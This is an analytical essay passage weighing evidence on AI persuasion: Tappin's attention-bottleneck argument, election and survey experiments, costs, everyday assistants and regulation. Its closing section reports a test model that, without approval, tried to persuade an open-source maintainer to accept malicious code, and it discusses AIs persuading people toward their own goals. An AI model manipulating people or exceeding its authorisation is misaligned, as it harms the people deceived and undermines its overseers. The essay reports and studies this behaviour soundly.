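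They have narrowed their wording since June. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, a newsletter on AI research, quoted their original conclusion that AI was more capable than "the most prepared, incentivized, and expert humans we could recruit". In the November version, they claim only that AI did better in text-based conversation than the experts they tested.

### What is left of Tappin's scepticism

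Tappin co-wrote the prediction in *Science* that AI could persuade better than experts, and later experiments confirmed it for text. His doubts are about how persuasive AI will affect whole populations. In his 2026 essay he called concern about that "rather overblown", mainly because few people may be willing to discuss politics with a chatbot, a reason that a victory over champion debaters hardly affects.

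Tappin wrote in the essay that "we're still awaiting reliable evidence" on whether AI can consistently outperform advertisements and trained people such as doorstep canvassers. Yet he co-authored the expert study, published in June 2026, in which AI beat professional canvassers. He may have written the passage before the study came out, or he may think that typing to strangers is too different from talking on a doorstep to settle the question.

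Linch reaches a lower estimate of AI's abilities by defining persuasion more broadly, to include building relationships, deceiving people and reshaping what they want. On that definition, Linch's best guess is that AI falls between the median person and the median professional. Linch accepts the laboratory results but gives more weight to how little effect AI persuasion seems to have had in the world. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because if Tappin is right that attention is the bottleneck, even a very persuasive AI would have had little visible effect so far.

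## From persuasive conversations to real-world influence

A simple multiplication illustrates Tappin's point about attention. Real-world influence, the change in average opinion across a population, is roughly the persuasive effect times the share of people who take part times the share of the effect that lasts. Suppose, for illustration, that a chatbot moves its users' opinions by 10 points on a 100-point scale, that 1% of a country talks to it, and that 40% of the effect lasts. Average opinion in the country then moves by 10 × 0.01 × 0.4 = 0.04 points.

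The 10 and the 40% are close to what the *Science* study measured, though it measured the 40% after a month, and many campaigns start much further ahead. In the expert study, only about 15% of AI's effect remained five to ten months after the conversations, which would cut the estimate to 0.015 points.

Neither answer is a share of votes. The calculation also assumes that people who choose to talk to a political chatbot are as easy to move as paid volunteers, and it leaves out the effects of what they repeat to friends and of the other side's chatbot. But it does show that non-participation reduces the effect by 99%, while fading reduces it by a bit more than half in the first month.

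### Why Tappin thinks few people will take part

In his 2026 essay, Tappin concluded that winning attention is a larger bottleneck than making the content more persuasive, because "people are busy, and most are not that interested in politics". Most experiments in this field use conversations of five to ten minutes. Tappin suspects that the people willing to talk to a political chatbot for that long may be a fraction of those who would watch a 15- or 30-second advertisement.

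Tappin and his *Science* co-authors made a similar point. According to LSE's summary, AI persuades best when people engage at length with arguments full of information, which may be the hardest thing to get them to do outside an experiment. Their participants did chat for much longer than they had to in order to be paid, so keeping people in a conversation may be easier than getting them to start one, at least among those who have already signed up for a study.

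The general version of the argument appears in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, an essay that the expert study's reference list credits to Tappin. Widely seen content often reaches tens or hundreds of times more people than typical content, but the best messages are rarely tens of times more persuasive than average ones. Since total influence depends on reach multiplied by persuasiveness, the one that varies more usually has the larger effect. AI was more persuasive than champion debaters, but by less than a factor of two, so debaters who reached twice as many people would still have had more influence.

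Tappin adds that a chatbot should be compared with whatever the campaign would have done without it. Control groups in these experiments usually receive no persuasion, whereas a real campaign would probably have sent an email or bought an advertisement. Going by the *Science* results for GPT-4o, a campaign that could have got the same people to read a written message would gain about 3 points from the chatbot, not 9. A video worth 2 points would have the same total effect as a 10-point conversation if it reached five times as many people.

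### Evidence from elections

Other researchers have tested chatbots on voters during real campaigns. In experiments published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues had chatbots argue for a leading candidate in the 2024 American presidential race and the 2025 Canadian and Polish elections. More than 2,000 people took part in the American experiment, according to *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025). After about six minutes, the chatbot supporting Kamala Harris had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her.

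That is well below the 10 points typical of policy issues, as expected when people already know the candidates. King's College London's *Weaponising AI* points out that it is still larger than the usual effect of video advertisements in survey experiments. Tappin seems less convinced, as he described the evidence comparing chatbots with video as mixed.

The chatbots were more persuasive when they argued about policy than about personality, and less persuasive when the researchers told them to avoid factual claims. Both findings fit the *Science* results, as does the chatbots' inaccuracy. According to *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the experiments, the pro-Trump chatbot made more inaccurate claims than the pro-Harris one.

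These experiments show that chatbots can still persuade people when the subject is a real election. They don't show whether people would choose to talk to the chatbots on their own, because the researchers recruited everyone who did. They also measured preferences, not votes, and the petition experiments that Tappin co-authored found that what changes opinions best may not be what gets people to act.

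Ordinary advertising shows that much of the persuasion measured in a survey can fail to carry over to an election. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) argues that people have overestimated AI's influence on election results. Tappin recommended the paper on Bluesky in July 2025, calling it a "tour de force".

Simon and Altay rely heavily on field experiments, which measure what campaigning does to voters who never volunteered for a study. They quote a 2017 analysis by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman that pooled 40 such experiments and found that campaign contact and advertising had an average effect of zero on how Americans voted in general elections. Nine new experiments by the same pair also averaged zero. In another study, researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for the six weeks before the 2020 election and found no effect on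 turnout or opinions of the candidates.

In survey experiments, by contrast, advertisements from the 2018 races had an average effect of 2.3 points. Chatbots' effects could shrink by a similar amount outside survey experiments. The drop might also be smaller, since a voter who replies to a chatbot is at least paying attention, while few people pay attention to the advertisements they scroll past.

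### Cost and uptake

Chatbots have a moderate advantage over traditional methods of persuading voters when the cost of reaching people is included. Chen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, start from the political scientist John Zaller's observation that voters must receive a message before they can accept it. They ran simulations that included the cost of getting voters to receive the message, and estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 with a chatbot, compared with $100 with traditional methods.

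This only works if the campaign can keep buying attention at the same price, and Chen and colleagues doubt that it can. They concluded that chatbots probably pose no substantial persuasion threat to democracies today because exposure is hard to scale up. They expect the risk to grow as more people use chatbots.

A test by researchers at Yale provides some direct evidence of how few people accept the invitation. The researchers used Facebook advertisements to offer people a small payment for discussing politics with an AI, as described in the *Science* news feature *AI chatbots are becoming experts at changing people's minds. What's their secret?* (August 2026). Of the 8,000 people who saw the offer, 73 (0.9%) exchanged at least two rounds of messages, according to a Chinese summary of the feature, Huxiu's *AI的说服，靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026). That is almost exactly the participation rate in the example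 above, even though these people were offered payment.

Campaigns in the 2026 American midterm elections did about as well by text message. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) cites one campaign whose chatbots got replies from only 1.7% of the voters they contacted. Between 10% and 20% of those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more. That is 17,000 replies for every million voters contacted, and between 1,700 and 3,400 people engaged for at least an hour. Conversations in a typical experiment last nine minutes, so the effect on those few could be larger than anything Tappin's team measured, though no published experiment has tested this.

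### The assistants people already use

Many people already ask AI assistants about politics without any campaign inviting them, whereas the argument so far assumes that the persuader has to find an audience. The UK's AI Security Institute surveyed 2,499 British adults around the 2024 general election and found that 32% of chatbot users, or 13% of all eligible voters, had used a chatbot for political information. Using 13% instead of 1% in the illustrative calculation raises the result from 0.04 points to 0.52.

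That would be a lot of influence, but the assistants those voters consulted weren't trying to win them over, so somebody would have to slant the answers first. Swaying people may not take a political argument. According to Huxiu, the *Science* feature also describes an experiment in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books and 68% of people chose that book, though people may be less careful about books than about votes.

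They may also resist persuasion less when they think it comes from an AI. In experiments in *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026), participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening, with what they believed was an AI or another person. An AI wrote the replies in both cases. People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many saw no point in arguing because they thought an AI couldn't change its position or didn't really have one. It is an open question whether this extends to issues such as immigration or abortion.

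Tappin discusses everyday use of chatbots separately from political persuasion, and again asks what people would have done otherwise. He cites experiments on crime rates and vaccine safety in which people who used ChatGPT were better informed than people who looked nothing up, and about as well informed as people who searched the internet. A British study with more topics and newer chatbots found the same. Comparisons with material written by experts gave mixed results. For now, replacing a search engine with a chatbot may not change public knowledge much.

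This is reassuring about assistants as they were when researchers tested them, but less so about what their owners could make them do. The attention argument is strong for a campaign with a new chatbot, but weak for a company whose assistant people already open every morning. This is one reason the concentration of power remains a worry even if political chatbots fail.

### Why so little of it is visible

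By late 2026, there was dispute over whether AI's persuasive effects in experiments carried over to the real world. Tadepalli argues that they do not. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements in the midterms, and Republicans, who did about 90% of the spending, lost badly. Polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points, whereas one would expect a late swing towards the Republicans if the advertisements had worked.

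The foreign propaganda operations that OpenAI has exposed look no more impressive. In the company's first report, none of the five operations scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far they spread. Some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying.

The midterm evidence is weaker than it looks. Advertisements made with AI don't test whether conversation persuades, and a polling error of four points would hide an effect close to the illustration's 0.04 points. The result is evidence against enormous influence by AI, which Tappin never predicted, but it doesn't rule out small effects. The propaganda reports are better evidence about motivated and unscrupulous actors, but they cover only the operations that OpenAI caught.

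Tadepalli's explanation also goes further than Tappin's. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because volunteers give the AI their time, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and treat it as a trustworthy source. If that is right, AI would have less effect outside the laboratory even on people who do talk to it, and low participation would reduce its influence further. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), a political science preprint, is closer to Tappin's view. It predicts that most people will keep consuming little political news and that AI will mostly reinforce existing habits.

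Linch gives a reason to suspect the opposite bias. Ratings by OpenAI's contractors placed GPT-4o's arguments at about the 78th percentile of human arguments from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView. In the covert Zurich experiment on the same forum, the model reached about the 98th. The two tests measured different things, and people go to that forum to have their views challenged, so they were not a hostile audience. Still, the Zurich experiment is a case of AI persuasion working on people who hadn't volunteered for a study.

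A campaign could settle much of this by randomly choosing which voters on a list its chatbot contacts, then surveying everyone on the list, including those who never replied to the chatbot. The difference between the contacted and uncontacted groups would reflect both how many people engaged with the chatbot and how much it persuaded them. A second survey some months later would show how much of the effect lasted.

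### Keeping track of the capability

Tappin has doubts about mass influence, but he still thinks it is important to measure AI's ability to persuade. He told LSE in February 2025 that he hoped research would keep pace with AI and give society accurate information about the risks. Part of his reason was that nobody knows how far or how fast AI will advance. Measurements of last year's models may be a poor guide to next year's, and people's habits can also change.

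Tracking the risk therefore means measuring each factor in the multiplication. Experiments can estimate how persuasive new models are, how accurate their claims are, whether people act on what they hear and how long the effect lasts. Measuring participation requires evidence from everyday life. In his essay, Tappin calls for better descriptions of what chatbot use is replacing, for whom and to what extent. He suggests borrowing methods from research on social media, such as time-use diaries and experiments in which people give up a service for a while. He admits that this is hard. Records of online activity miss what people do offline, people misremember their own habits, and widespread adoption changes the alternatives, since the friend you would have called may be using a chatbot too.

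The AI Security Institute does much of the experimental work. Its Human Influence team has run dozens of studies with more than 80,000 participants in two years, according to the institute's *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026). A job advert from the institute lists deception, flattery and emotional relationships with AI among the team's subjects, along with ways to reduce the risks. Some of this work covers the long relationships that Tappin's experiments left out. Gausen's *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk about the team's findings, reports that people came to seek more companionship from AI while enjoying it less.

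Developers have disagreed about whether persuasion belongs in their frameworks for severe risks. In April 2025, OpenAI removed it from the categories its Preparedness Framework tracks and left it to other policies, such as limits on political campaigning. That September, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its Frontier Safety Framework.

Testing is uneven as well. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes persuasion among its risk areas, but in one of its tests another AI model, OpenAI's o4-mini, plays the voter. Nearly all the models persuaded it more than half the time. This test is cheap and easy to repeat with every new model, but the results are poor evidence of how people would respond.

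The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that signatories agree to assess. The EU's AI Act also includes a binding ban on manipulative techniques, which Tappin notes applies even when the harm is unintended. He knew of no major enforcement case by mid-2026. The ban concerns harmful uses, so a company can lawfully build an extremely persuasive model.

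### Misuse and an AI's own goals

Nearly everything Tappin has said about the dangers concerns people who use AI to persuade other people. AI safety researchers also worry that an AI might persuade people in pursuit of its own goals. Tadepalli describes the fear that an AI could convince humans to act for it before it is able to act in the world by itself. Tappin has said little in public about this risk, or about loss of control over AI more generally.

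He came closest to the wider debate in October 2025, when he recommended *The Intelligence Curse* on Bluesky. The series of essays is about who would hold power after artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can). He called it an "insightful long-read" and quoted its claim that powerful actors would lose their incentive to invest in ordinary people, much as states rich in oil or minerals neglect their citizens today. The worry in that passage is about people with power, and persuasion doesn't come up. He also may not agree with everything in the series.

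His attention argument is little reassurance about an AI with its own goals. Such a system wouldn't need to persuade a whole population and might need only one engineer, who already spends all day working with it. The AI Security Institute saw something similar in its own testing in the summer of 2026, when a model working on a cybersecurity challenge tried to persuade the maintainer of an open-source project to accept malicious code. The goal wasn't entirely the model's own, since people had given it the challenge, but the institute had not approved the attempt.
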